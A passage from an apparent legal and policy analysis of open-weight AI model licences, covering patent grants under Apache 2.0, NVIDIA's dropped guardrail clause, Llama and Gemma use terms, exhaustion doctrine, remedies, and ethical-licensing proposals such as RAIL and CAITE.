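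| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | OpenMDW-1.1 | Express, for patent rights "included or embodied" in the release | Patent or copyright suits over the release, unless in response to one; the user loses every right |

The dates matter because developers change licences between releases. Google released Gemma under its own terms until Gemma 4, which uses Apache 2.0. The Kimi row does not cover the later K3 models, whose terms may differ.

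Llama's licence leaves Meta in the strongest position. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, so Meta can still use its patents to block its largest competitors. The licence's termination clause is also the broadest in the table. A modifier who claims that Llama's outputs infringe a copyright loses the right to use the model, even if no patent is involved. Dolan notes that NVIDIA's earlier Nemotron licence also covered claims about outputs.

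### Four disputes under Apache 2.0

Suppose the developer holds a patent on the architecture of the base model from the earlier examples and releases the model under Apache 2.0. A modifier holds patents on the forecasting counter and on the fine-tuning method that trains only the most-used sub-networks. The modifier sells access to a derivative that uses both of these inventions, and it has never submitted anything to the developer.

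If the developer sues the modifier over the architecture patent, the modifier should win, because every user of the base model has a licence to that patent. The modifier can therefore sell the forecasting system and the developer still cannot, whereas without the licence each side could have kept it off the market until 2044. The developer could sue successfully only over a patent that does not cover the base model, such as one on a different fine-tuning method.

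If the developer puts the forecasting counter into its next model and the modifier sues, Apache 2.0 gives the developer no defence, because the modifier never became a contributor. The modifier also keeps its licence to the first model, because the suit concerns the second. If the modifier uses the second model too, it loses its patent licence for that model, though it may be able to do without it.

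The termination clause will rarely help against patents on later improvements, because it applies only when someone alleges that the licensed model itself infringes a patent. If that model was already public when the modifier filed, it is prior art, and a valid patent on a later improvement cannot also cover it. The clause is more useful against companies whose patents are older than the release. Even then, losing the patent licence hurts a company only if it needs the developer's patents. If the developer has none, the company can sue and keep using the model.

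In the third dispute, the modifier sues a second modifier who used the patented fine-tuning method to adapt the base model to insurance policies. The second modifier has the developer's permission, but this does not cover another company's patents. The first modifier keeps its own licence because its claim is about how the second modifier trained the model, not about the base model. If it claimed that the base model infringed one of its patents, it would lose the licence, because the clause protects "any entity", not just the developer.

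The result could change if the first modifier had published its derivative under Apache 2.0 and the second had started from that. The first modifier would then have licensed the patents that its derivative necessarily infringes. These include the patent on the forecasting counter, which operates whenever the derivative runs, but probably not the patent on the fine-tuning method, which running the derivative does not use. The second modifier could use the counter but might still owe royalties for using the fine-tuning method.

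Finally, an outsider with an older patent on routing sues the developer, both modifiers and several hosts. The outsider has contributed nothing to the model and granted no licence, so Apache 2.0 gives the defendants no permission to use its patent. The licence also doesn't promise that the model is free of other people's rights, so each defendant has to pay for its own defence. If the outsider uses the model, it loses its patent licence for the model when it files the suit, and the developer can countersue. If it makes no products and only collects royalties, it faces neither risk.

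### Why modifiers keep more than developers

In all four disputes, the developer has licensed the patent that covers its own model, but the modifier has licensed none of its patents. Apache 2.0 requires a patent licence only from people who release or contribute material, not from people who only use it. If each side holds one important patent, the developer is now in a much weaker bargaining position, because it needs the modifier's permission to sell the improved system and the modifier already has the developer's.

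A modifier can give up this advantage. If it submits its improvement to the developer and the developer includes it, the modifier becomes a contributor and licenses the relevant patents to every user. Publishing the derivative under Apache 2.0 similarly licenses them to anyone who builds on that derivative, including the developer. But the developer might still need permission to write its own forecasting counter for a new model trained from scratch, since that model would not build on the modifier's release.

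A modifier who wants to keep control of a derivative can offer it only as a hosted service, or publish it with different terms for their own changes, which section 4 of Apache 2.0 allows. MIT and OpenMDW do not require modifiers to share their patents either. Under Llama's licence, modifiers own their modifications and do not have to grant patent rights in return.

The advantage matters only if the modifier has a valid patent, and most modifiers do not. A developer may also accept giving up more than it gets back if the release brings it business. The developers most exposed are those that expect to build their next model on other people's improvements.

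### Share-alike and grant-back terms

A share-alike licence, also called copyleft, requires people who distribute a modified work to release it on the same terms. The best-known example that covers patents is version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), which was written for software. Anyone who distributes a modified version must license all of it under GPLv3. They must also license any of their patents that someone would infringe by using that version. If the developer had chosen GPLv3 and the modifier had distributed its derivative, the developer could have used the forecasting counter in later versions under the same licence.

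The GPL's duty to release source code works less well for models than for software. It arises only when someone distributes a copy, so it does not apply to a modifier who runs the derivative as a service. A related licence, the AGPL, also requires modifiers to offer source code to people who use the software over a network. Both licences rely on copyright. If weights have no copyright, a modifier may not need the permission that carries the duty, and the developer could then rely only on contract.

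Share-alike terms also put off users. Cooley warns companies that such terms can conflict with keeping their own source code secret. Share-alike terms also make models harder to merge. If two models have different share-alike licences, and each licence requires the merged model to use its own terms, nobody can distribute the merged model without breaking one of the licences.

A grant-back is narrower because the user promises to license improvement patents to the developer, and sometimes to other users, but can keep the code and weights private. It suits hosted derivatives better because the duty can apply even if the user distributes nothing. The developer would draft it as a contract and ask people to accept it before downloading, so it would become less effective as unofficial copies spread.

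The main drawback of a grant-back is that it can discourage the improvements it is meant to share. Suppose the forecasting counter costs 35 to develop. The modifier would earn 60 if it alone could sell the improved system, but only 20 if the developer could sell it too. The modifier would therefore gain 25 without a grant-back but lose 15 with one, so under a grant-back it would not develop the counter, and the developer would have no improvement to use. A grant-back does less harm when the modifier would have made the improvement anyway for its own use.

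Competition law also limits these terms. The US Supreme Court held in *Transparent-Wrap Machine Corp. v. Stokes & Smith Co.* (1947) that a requirement to hand over improvement patents, a form of grant-back, is not automatically unlawful. US competition authorities judge each grant-back by its effects and are less concerned if the improver can still license the patent to others. EU rules are stricter about exclusive grant-backs, which do not qualify for the general exemption for technology licences.

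A developer can reduce the harm by requiring modifiers to license only the patents that their derivatives use, and only for models built on the same base. The modifier in the example could then charge anyone who put the forecasting counter into an unrelated model, while the developer could use it in new versions of its own model. But the modifier would still compete with the developer to sell the improved system, so it would need enough income from makers of other models to make up for what it lost to that competition.

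## Whether a developer can forbid the removal of safeguards

A developer cannot keep a safeguard in place by patenting it. A patent lets its owner stop people from using the invention, and someone who removes a safeguard has stopped using it. Suppose a developer patents a filter that checks a model's answer as it is generated and stops it if it becomes dangerous. A company hosting the model would infringe the patent by copying the filter, but not by deleting it. The patent may even reduce safety, because other developers who want the filter must pay for it or do without.

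Refusals trained into the weights raise the same problem. A patent on a method of training a model to refuse covers whoever performs that training, and removing the refusals does not repeat the method.

A developer can use a patent to forbid the removal of safeguards only if the patent covers something that the modified model keeps. The architecture claim from the earlier examples meets this requirement, because someone who trains away the model's refusals still runs a model with the patented router. The developer can therefore license the patent on the condition that users leave the safeguards in place, even though the router has nothing to do with safety.

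A developer could also patent a method of removing safeguards and refuse to license it. But the patent would cover only that method, and its published text would explain how to use it. As with other patents on training methods, people who only ran the finished model would not infringe it.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model with enough further training, and that they have already done so in thousands of published text models.

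### NVIDIA's changing licence

The chipmaker NVIDIA added a clause against disabling safeguards to its standard model licence and later dropped it.

| Version | Clause on safeguards | Acts licensed | Can NVIDIA end the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | None | Using, making, selling and importing, as well as copying, modifying and distributing | Yes, for breach of the terms |
| January and April 2025 | Disabling or weakening a guardrail ends the licence | Same | Yes, and automatically if the user disables a guardrail |
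| October 2025 | Same, unless the user has a similar guardrail | Same | Same |
| April 2026 | None | Copying, modifying, displaying, performing, sublicensing and distributing | No, unless the user brings a patent or copyright suit over the model or its outputs |

In June 2024, NVIDIA prohibited illegal uses such as unlawful surveillance and encouraged users to take reasonable steps against harm, but did not mention guardrails. By 6 January 2025, its licence for Cosmos, a family of models that generate video, included a guardrail clause (NVIDIA, 2025). Anyone who chose to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail in the model automatically lost all rights under the licence. NVIDIA kept this wording in the 28 April version.

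The clause could cover safeguards outside the weights. The licence defined the "Model" to include any software shared under it, and the Cosmos documentation named a separate program as the model's guardrail. Someone who ran the unchanged weights without that program arguably broke the terms.

The words "reduce the efficacy of" could also cover people who meant no harm. Casper and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model more likely to give dangerous help. A company that fine-tuned a model on commercial leases might weaken the model's refusals and lose its licence without noticing.

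On 24 October 2025, NVIDIA narrowed the clause so that a user lost the licence only for disabling a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". A hospital could therefore replace a filter that blocked all discussion of overdoses with one designed for doctors. But NVIDIA did not define "substantially similar" or offer to approve replacements in advance, and the leasing company would still risk losing the licence if it did not realise it needed a replacement.

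The licence that NVIDIA wrote for its Nemotron models in December 2025 already lacked the guardrail clause. NVIDIA (2026), a general agreement released on 2 April 2026, has almost the same text and also omits the clause. NVIDIA has since used OpenMDW for some models, including Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August. People who took a model under a 2025 version that contained the clause are still bound by it unless NVIDIA relicenses that model.

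The versions of NVIDIA's licence up to October 2025 licensed every act that can directly infringe a patent, so a court would probably read the grant as covering NVIDIA's patents even though it did not mention them. Those versions also excluded any implied licence beyond that grant. A user who disabled a guardrail under the 2025 terms therefore lost patent permission along with all other rights under the licence, and would infringe by continuing to run a model that an NVIDIA patent covered.

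The April 2026 agreement lists only acts that copyright law reserves. Its grant closely follows the copyright section of Apache 2.0, but it has no equivalent of the Apache patent section. Read literally, it gives no patent permission. Users still have a good argument that permission is implied, because NVIDIA confirms in the same document that the models are "commercially usable" and no longer rules out implied licences. They would have to rely on the same arguments as users of a model under the MIT licence. NVIDIA has not made any patent permission they have conditional on keeping the safeguards.

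### The use terms of Llama and Gemma

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still forbids the removal of safeguards. Users agree not to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", enable functions that Meta disabled, or help others do either. The word "intentionally" protects the leasing company. However, the policy has no exception for replacing safeguards or for research, so a safety researcher appears to break it by removing a model's refusals in order to measure how dangerous the model could become.

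Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes this policy part of the licence. If a user breaks the policy, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. NVIDIA's clause, by contrast, ends the licence automatically.

Google's terms for the Gemma models before Gemma 4 are less clear. The *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters" among dangerous, illegal or malicious activities. The word "filters" suggests separate programs more than refusals learned in training, though the same item also prohibits intentionally making Gemma act against the policy. A museum that trained a model to stop refusing questions about medieval weapons might therefore break Meta's terms but comply with Google's.

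Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) reserve the company's right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise". Google could realistically do this for a model on its own servers, but it has no obvious way to switch off a copy on someone else's computer.

Google abandoned these terms for Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0 on the same day as NVIDIA's new agreement. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) said developers would no longer have to navigate "prescriptive terms of service". It also reported over 400 million downloads of Gemma models and more than 100,000 variants, too many for Google to check one by one.

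### Licensing a patent for some uses only

The most direct way for a developer to forbid the removal of safeguards is a field-of-use restriction, which permits some uses of a patented invention and not others. The US Supreme Court upheld one in *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938). The American Transformer Company had a licence to make and sell patented amplifiers for private use, such as in home radios, but not for cinemas. It sold some to General Talking Pictures for cinema equipment, and both companies knew the licence did not allow this. The court held that both had infringed. *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark Int'l, Inc* (2017, via Midpage) summarises the case as allowing a patent owner to sue when a licensee knowingly sells outside the licence.

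A developer could license its architecture patent only for models that keep their original safeguards or equivalent ones, much as some holders of gene-editing patents prohibit particular uses in their licenses. A modifier who removed the safeguards would be acting without permission. So would a host that ran the modified model, even if it did not know the safeguards were gone, because direct infringement does not require knowledge.

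The permitted field is hard to define. Suppose a model refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests when the developer releases it and 91% after a modifier fine-tunes it on lease documents. If the licence requires only that safeguards remain "in place", either side could win a dispute. A licence that specified a test and a minimum score would be easier to apply, but a modifier could train the model to pass that test but fail others.

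### Exhaustion

A field-of-use restriction binds people who make or sell the invention under a licence, but not someone who buys a finished product from an authorised seller, because that sale exhausts the owner's patent rights in the product. A patent owner who sells a machine likewise cannot use the patent to control how the buyer uses it.

*Quanta v. LG Electronics* (2008) concerned patents that LG had licensed to Intel, which made computer chips. Under a separate agreement, Intel told its customers that the licence did not cover combining its chips with other companies' parts. The computer maker Quanta combined them anyway. LG sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for Quanta. As the Federal Circuit later explained in *LifeScan Scotland, Ltd. v. Shasta Technologies, LLC* (2013), the chips contained everything inventive about the patents, and Quanta had only added standard parts. The sale of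 the chips therefore exhausted even LG's patents on methods that the finished computers carried out.

Published weights and their code resemble Intel's chips because they contain everything inventive about the router and the counter, and the user supplies only an ordinary computer. If publishing a model counts as transferring an item, the developer probably can no longer use its architecture patent to control that copy. It could still enforce a patent on a fine-tuning method, because someone who fine-tunes the model adds an inventive step that the file does not contain.

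The case closest to the removal of a safeguard concerned printer cartridges. Lexmark sold some cartridges at a discount to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. It fitted these cartridges with a microchip that stopped them from working if refilled. Other companies got around the chip, refilled the cartridges and resold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the Supreme Court held that these companies had not infringed Lexmark's patents. Justia's *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc* (2017) summarises the rule that a sale exhausts all of the owner's patent rights in the item, whatever restrictions the owner tries to impose. Lexmark could still sue its customers for breaking their agreement, but the refilling companies had never signed it.

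Developers who publish weights usually charge nothing, but this does not help them avoid exhaustion. LifeScan made blood sugar meters that use disposable strips. It expected to profit from the strips, so it sold 40% of the meters below cost and gave away the rest to patients through health care providers. When Shasta sold cheaper strips for the same meters, LifeScan sued over its patent on the measuring method. A trial judge thought that LifeScan had kept its rights in the free meters because it received nothing for them. The Federal Circuit disagreed, with Judge Reyna dissenting. JPTOS's *Lifescan v. Shasta* quotes the court as applying exhaustion to "all authorized transfers of title in property".

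A developer is unlikely to succeed by arguing that its transfer of title was conditional on keeping the safeguards. It could point out that FindLaw's *Lifescan Scotland, Ltd. v. Shasta Technologies, LLC* (2013) describes the ruling as covering an "unconditional" transfer. But four years later, in *Lexmark*, the Supreme Court rejected an older Federal Circuit rule that had let sellers enforce clearly stated restrictions through patent suits. A stronger argument is that the developer never transferred title to anything.

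### Why exhaustion does not permit new copies

Even if the developer did transfer an item, exhaustion would not let the recipient make new copies of it. Monsanto held patents on soybeans that survive a common weedkiller. An Indiana farmer, Vernon Bowman, bought ordinary soybeans from a grain elevator, expecting many of them to have the trait. He planted them, sprayed the field so that only resistant plants survived, and saved seed from each crop to plant the next. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), a unanimous Supreme Court held that he could eat the beans, resell them or feed them to animals, but could not use them to make new patented beans.

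By the same reasoning, someone who downloaded a model could run their own copy but could not supply copies to everyone else. They could probably alter their copy too. In *Wilbur-Ellis v. Kuther* (1964), the Supreme Court allowed the buyers of second-hand fish-canning machines to adapt them for smaller cans, which it considered close to repair. Removing a safeguard from one's own copy looks much the same, since it leaves the router and counter unchanged.

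Running a model also involves copying, because the computer loads the weights from disk into memory. The court in *Bowman* said its ruling did not cover every self-replicating product, and that copying might be an incidental step in using an item for another purpose. Loading a model into memory fits that description well, but copying it onto a thousand servers to sell access does not. A commercial host would therefore be in a weaker position than a law firm with a single copy.

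### Is a download a transfer or a licence to copy?

All of this depends on whether a download transfers an item. Lexmark no longer has a cartridge after selling it, but a developer keeps its original file when someone downloads a model, because the downloader's computer writes a new one. An American appeals court relied on a similar point in *Capitol Records v. ReDigi* (2018), a copyright case about a website for reselling digital music. The owner of a CD may resell it, but the court held that this right did not protect ReDigi because moving a music file to its server created a new copy.

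The opposing argument is that the downloader looks like an owner, because they keep the file for good and owe no further payment. Courts do not rely only on a publisher's statement that it "licenses" its product. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), another copyright case, the Ninth Circuit also asked whether the agreement significantly restricted transfers of the software and imposed notable limits on its use. Llama's terms limit use, but they let people pass the model on freely as long as the terms go with it.

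The licence view seems stronger for downloads, because someone who downloads a model already needs permission to make copies, which the licence provides. The Supreme Court said in *Lexmark* that restrictions on licensees raise fewer concerns than restrictions on buyers, because a licence limits what someone may do and does not pass title to a product. If courts take this view, a developer can limit its patent licence to models with safeguards, and exhaustion will not override that limit. No court has decided this question for model weights.

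The answer is different for a model sold inside a device. Someone who buys a robot with the weights stored in it owns the robot, so the sale exhausts the developer's patent rights in it. The buyer could remove the model's safeguards without infringing those patents, even if the manual forbids it.

European law might treat more downloads as sales. In *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a software company sells a copy when a customer downloads it and pays a fee for permanent use. But that case concerned copyright, and most open-weight models are free of charge. The Agreement on a Unified Patent Court lets a patent owner oppose further sales of a product on "legitimate grounds", even where the owner's rights would otherwise be exhausted. A developer could argue that a missing safeguard is such a ground, but this is untested.

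### Conditions and promises

A licence can make keeping a model's safeguards either a condition of using the model or a promise by the user. A user who removes the safeguards in breach of a condition has no permission to use the model and therefore infringes. If the user only promised to keep them, the user still has permission, and the developer can sue only for breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model trains, published by a project that Robert Jacobsen led. The licence let people copy and modify the code "provided that" they credited the source and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial judge treated this as only a breach of contract, but the Federal Circuit held that the terms were conditions, so Katzer could be liable for copyright infringement. The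 court also recognised that people who give software away can have economic interests in how others use it.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) reached the opposite result. Blizzard's terms for the online game World of Warcraft prohibited bots, programs that play the game automatically, and MDY sold one. The Ninth Circuit held that the ban was only a promise by the player, rather than a condition of the licence. It also held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Players who used bots broke Blizzard's terms but did not infringe its copyright, because they copied nothing extra.

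Under this rule, the type of safeguard matters. Training away a refusal adapts the weights. If copyright protects the weights, the copyright owner controls their adaptation, so a ban on such training can be a condition of the licence. But running the unchanged model without its filter adapts nothing, so under *MDY* a ban on doing so would be only a promise. A patent covers use itself, so a patent licence can make the filter a condition of running the model.

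The three companies' terms vary in strength. Under NVIDIA's 2025 versions, the rights were "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance and ended automatically, which is close to ideal for the developer. *MDY* is particularly relevant to NVIDIA's terms because the court applied Delaware law, as NVIDIA's licence requires, and noted that Delaware courts read unclear terms as promises where they can. Llama users "agree" not to remove safety measures, which sounds more like a promise. However, a user who carries on after Meta ends the licence no longer has permission.

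Blizzard did win on another ground. US law prohibits selling tools that get around technical controls on access to a copyrighted work, and MDY's bot evaded a program that kept bots out of the game. A developer's argument that a model's refusals are such a control looks weak, because refusals limit what the model writes, and anyone who has downloaded the weights already has access to the entire work.

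### People who receive only the derivative

Suppose a modifier downloads a model under NVIDIA's October 2025 terms, removes its guardrail and posts the derivative under an MIT licence. A hosting company finds the derivative and sells access to it. The modifier has lost its NVIDIA licence, but it is less certain whether NVIDIA can do anything about the hosting company.

NVIDIA's text said that anyone who used a derivative agreed to its terms. US courts do not bind people to terms they had no reasonable chance to see. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the court held that people who downloaded free software had not agreed to a licence they would have found only by scrolling past the download button. The hosting company has a stronger argument than those users, because the page it used showed a different licence.

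NVIDIA's terms also did little to ensure that later users saw them. Someone who passed on the original model had to include the agreement, but someone who distributed a derivative could offer it on different terms. Meta requires a copy of its licence with derivatives as well. For the older Gemma models, Google goes further still and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the use restrictions in their own agreement as an enforceable provision and to tell later users about them. The recipient then makes a promise to the modifier, and Google might be able to enforce that promise if the agreement was meant to benefit Google. But this works only if everyone in the chain complies, and someone who has removed a model's safeguards may not do so.

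A patent does not depend on this chain. The hosting company needs NVIDIA's permission for any NVIDIA patent that the derivative still uses, and a modifier cannot grant that permission by attaching an MIT licence. The company's best argument is that NVIDIA offered its licence to everyone, that the company accepted the offer directly, and that it disabled nothing because the guardrail was already gone. NVIDIA could reply that running a model without its guardrail bypasses the guardrail.

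The wording allows either reading. NVIDIA's separate Community Model License also prohibits disabling guardrails in derivatives, but it has the same weakness when a derivative no longer has any guardrails. A licence that permitted people to run only models with the safeguard or an equivalent would avoid the problem, because it would not matter who had removed the safeguard.

### Remedies against a modifier

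A developer with a good legal claim still has to find the person who removed the safeguard. It can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the repository to disclose the account details, but these may lead only to a disposable email address. If that person works abroad, a US patent may not cover what they did.

Asking the repository to remove the file is quicker than suing. US copyright law has a standard takedown procedure, which Meta used against copies of Llama, but patent law has no equivalent. A developer that sends a copyright notice may have to defend the doubtful claim that copyright covers model weights. A repository can also remove a model voluntarily, for instance if the upload breaks its rules. Removal does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, which is one reason some developers prefer to remove dangerous material from the training data.

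Damages are also a poor remedy. Contract damages compensate the developer only for its own losses, and it may have lost nothing if the model was free. They don't cover harm to other people from a dangerous model, because those people are not parties to the contract. Patent law guarantees at least a reasonable royalty, but it is hard to say what royalty two companies would have agreed on when the developer gives permission free to everyone who keeps the safeguards and would never sell it to anyone else.

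An injunction would be more useful. A developer that licenses its patents for free usually struggles to show irreparable harm under *eBay*, but this developer could argue that it permits only safeguarded models and that the altered version damages its reputation. It could add that the public interest favours an order against a dangerous product. It would need evidence of actual harm. After Jacobsen won his appeal, the trial judge still refused him a preliminary injunction because he had not shown that the copying had harmed him. The parties settled in 2010.

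A developer that has given unconditional permission has none of these remedies. Google cannot now ban users from removing Gemma 4's safeguards, because the Apache 2.0 grant is irrevocable. It could only put stricter terms on its next model. By contrast, NVIDIA's license versions up to October 2025 let the company update the terms to comply with new laws and required users to accept the update or stop using the model. If Congress had made safeguards compulsory, NVIDIA could have applied the rule to models it had already released. The April 2026 agreement does not give NVIDIA this power.

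### The case for safeguard clauses

The strongest reason to include a safeguard clause is that it can influence many users without a lawsuit, because they are identifiable companies with assets and lawyers. A bank, for example, reads the licence before it adopts a model and will not knowingly run one that it has no right to use. It may also have promised its customers that its software infringes nobody's rights.

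Commercial hosts matter most for enforcement. Suppose 400 people run an altered model privately and three hosts sell access to it to a total of 50,000 customers. The developer will never find most of the 400, but it can write to the three hosts. Each host would have to weigh the income from one derivative against the risk of a patent suit and of losing its licence to the original model, which may bring in far more. A host that expects such letters also has a reason to check derivatives before offering them.

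Companies that obey these clauses are also the least likely to want a dangerous model, and a criminal with a private copy can ignore the clauses. The harm a clause prevents therefore depends on how much misuse passes through commercial hosts. A clause can also deter safety researchers and companies with good reasons to change how a model refuses. NVIDIA's October 2025 exception for replacement guardrails reduced this problem, and Meta's clause covers only intentional removal, which protects people who weaken a safeguard by accident. Few developers own an architecture patent that every derivative needs, but one that did could combine NVIDIA's exception with Meta's limit, add an exception for research, and make the resulting clause a condition of using the patent.

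## Proposals to make patent licences carry safety conditions

A safeguard clause like NVIDIA's covers only one company's models. Several researchers have proposed more broadly that the owners of patents or other rights in widely used AI techniques license them only to people who follow safety rules. Some patent owners in biology have used a similar approach, which scholars call ethical licensing. They have licensed inventions on the condition that nobody uses them for certain purposes the owner considers wrong, even if those purposes are lawful.

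### Gene-editing licences

The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre in Massachusetts, owns some of the basic patents on CRISPR, a technique for changing chosen stretches of DNA in living cells. In September 2016 it announced a licence that let the seed company Monsanto use CRISPR in agriculture, for example to develop drought-resistant crops. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes three bans that Monsanto had to accept. Monsanto could not make gene drives, which are altered genes that spread through a population unusually fast and can change an ecosystem. It also could not make sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones every year, or do research aimed at selling tobacco products.

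Two years earlier, the Broad had given Editas Medicine an exclusive licence to develop human treatments. Editas agreed not to modify human embryos or germ cells (eggs and sperm) for any purpose, and not to modify animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people.

Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to enforce gene-drive patents against academics who used the technology without disclosing their research plans and the safety and ethical issues involved. Such a threat is credible in the United States because patent law there barely exempts university research. It is also easier to check whether a laboratory has published its plan than whether it has obeyed a ban on harm. A patent owner in AI could similarly require licensees to publish the results of safety tests.

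In *Role of Patents and Licensing in the Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021), Matthews, Brown and colleagues found that ethical licensing was still relatively rare.

### Advantages and barriers

Guerrini and colleagues give four reasons to use patent licences while policymakers are still deciding what to do:

- A patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus, and often foresees problems early because it developed the technology.
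- Courts can enforce a licence, unlike most professional guidelines.
- The parties can fit the terms to a particular project, whereas legislation is blunt.
- A company that has negotiated a restriction is more likely to accept it.

The last two advantages depend on negotiation. Monsanto could discuss its terms with the Broad, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same licence.

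Guerrini and colleagues also see patent expiry as an advantage, because the restrictions last long enough for society to deliberate but are not permanent. Restrictions that expire are better suited to a temporary pause than to a lasting danger. A restriction tied to Google's first transformer patent would end in 2038, regardless of what models could do by then.

They also see several barriers. A restriction makes a licence less valuable, so the owner must accept a lower price. Owners may not want responsibility for judging how a technology will affect distant communities, and it may be unclear which restrictions would prevent harm. Different owners may choose conflicting terms, or one may license a lucrative use that the others refuse.

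A developer that gives its model away earns no royalties, but adding conditions to the licence can still drive users to a rival model that has none, as is now the case with Gemma 4.

### Whether owners enforced the terms

The best-documented attempt to enforce safety conditions through a patent licence concerns a genetic test. In 1993 a Duke University team led by the neurologist Alan Roses linked a variant of the APOE gene to Alzheimer's disease. Duke obtained patents and licensed them exclusively to Athena Diagnostics. Roses wanted the licence to prevent the testing of healthy people, because many carriers never develop the disease and many patients do not carry the variant. The licence allowed Athena to test only patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed with dementia.

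Stanford Law School's *Using Patents as a Gavel* (2024) reports that in March 2008 Smart Genetics, which had a sublicence from Athena, began selling risk tests directly to the public. Duke repeatedly told the company that this broke the terms. Smart Genetics stopped selling the tests, and by October it had closed. When the genetics company 23andMe announced an Alzheimer's risk report in 2011, Roses publicly pointed to Duke's patent and its rules.

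These were letters and warnings, and the account mentions no lawsuit. They suggest a patent owner can put real pressure on a small company that depends on the owner's licence, though Smart Genetics may have closed for other reasons. Stanford Law School stresses that Duke gave up income by staying out of predictive testing. But the restriction also kept competitors away from Athena, which had an effective monopoly on APOE testing, so it served commercial as well as ethical ends.

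The Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *Mayo v. Prometheus* cast doubt on the validity of patents like Duke's. Patents on AI methods face a similar risk under the test for abstract ideas. A safety condition lasts only as long as the patent behind it, so anyone who dislikes the condition has a reason to challenge the patent.

Ethical licences also failed to prevent the best-known misuse of CRISPR. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them immune to HIV. The Broad had forbidden this kind of work, but its agreement bound Editas, not a university researcher in Shenzhen. According to *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021), it was the Chinese authorities who punished him.

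### Responsible AI licences

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) proposed licences that let people use, change and share a model but forbid certain uses. Several of these researchers belonged to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative.

The developer chooses what to forbid, based on an ethical guideline or the model's known weaknesses. For example, the licence for a weather model trained only on data from the north-eastern United States could forbid forecasts for anywhere else. Anyone who passes the model on must include the whole licence, and the limits also apply to derivatives. If a user breaks the limits, the developer can end the licence, demand that the user destroy all copies, and name the user on its website for a year.

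Passing the limits on unchanged can defeat their purpose. If a modifier retrained the weather model on Florida data until it predicted Florida's weather well, the licence would still forbid using it there.

Contractor and colleagues adapted their sample licence from Apache 2.0 but kept only the copyright permission, even though they list patents among the rights that a developer can license. If copyright does not protect weights, someone who ignores the licence's limits on use has at most broken a contract. A developer with a patent that covers use of the model could license it for permitted uses only, so that other uses would infringe the patent.

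The sample licence restricts how people use a model but not how they modify it. Someone who trained away the model's refusals would comply as long as neither they nor anyone under their control used the modified model for a forbidden purpose.

The open-source lawyer Kate Downing rejected this approach in a 2023 post titled *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. Vague wording is one difficulty. The sample licence forbids using the model to spread "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", and opposing political parties would disagree about which speeches that covers. Contractor and colleagues recognise the problem. They cite an older software licence that required people to use the program "for Good, not Evil", and observe that most users could persuade themselves they complied. They recommend standard clauses for developers to choose from, as photographers choose among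 Creative Commons licences. Standard clauses would make licences easier to compare, but a court would still have to decide what counts as propaganda.

Contractor and colleagues also concede that an independent developer would struggle to enforce a licence against a large corporation, and that some violations are hard to detect. They suggest public lists of violations and free legal help for developers with complaints against the same company. They add that cutting off a customer of a hosted service is easier than suing, but this does not help once the weights are public.

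They consider adoption perhaps the greatest challenge. Studies of open-source software found that permissive licences attract more contributors and may lead people to abandon competing projects with stricter terms. Some licences also cannot be combined, because GPLv3 does not let anyone add use restrictions to code released under it.

### Copyleft with a trusted enforcer

Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner addressed the enforcement problem in *Leveraging IP for AI governance*, published in *Science* in 2023. They called their plan Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement, or CAITE. Schmit and Wagner explained it to a general audience in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023). It works as follows:

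1. Developers release models and training data for free under a licence with ethical duties, such as assessing an application's risks, labelling deepfakes and reporting bias.
2. These duties follow the material into anything that people build from it.
3. The developers give their enforcement powers to a single body.
4. That body fines offenders, issues warnings and recalls, encourages whistleblowers, and helps developers adopt new standards as the technology changes.

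Schmit and Wagner compare this body to a patent troll, a company that buys patents to make money by suing people. The body would be a "troll for good", accountable to the community of AI developers. It would relieve small developers of lawsuits they cannot afford.

Giving one body these powers would be difficult because, in the United States, an owner generally cannot transfer the right to sue while keeping the rest of a copyright or patent. Righthaven, a company that sued websites for copying newspaper articles, lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2013 because the newspaper's owner had kept control of the copyrights. Developers would therefore have to transfer real ownership or exclusive rights to the enforcer, or join its lawsuits. A large company has little reason to give its most important patents to a body it does not control.

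Fines are another problem. A private organisation cannot fine someone who never agreed to its rules. If someone did agree, US courts still will not enforce a contractual payment meant to punish rather than to estimate a loss. Schmit and Wagner describe the enforcer as "quasi-governmental" and leave open who would run it. A legislature could give the enforcer the power to impose fines, but the plan would lose much of the speed that was its main attraction.

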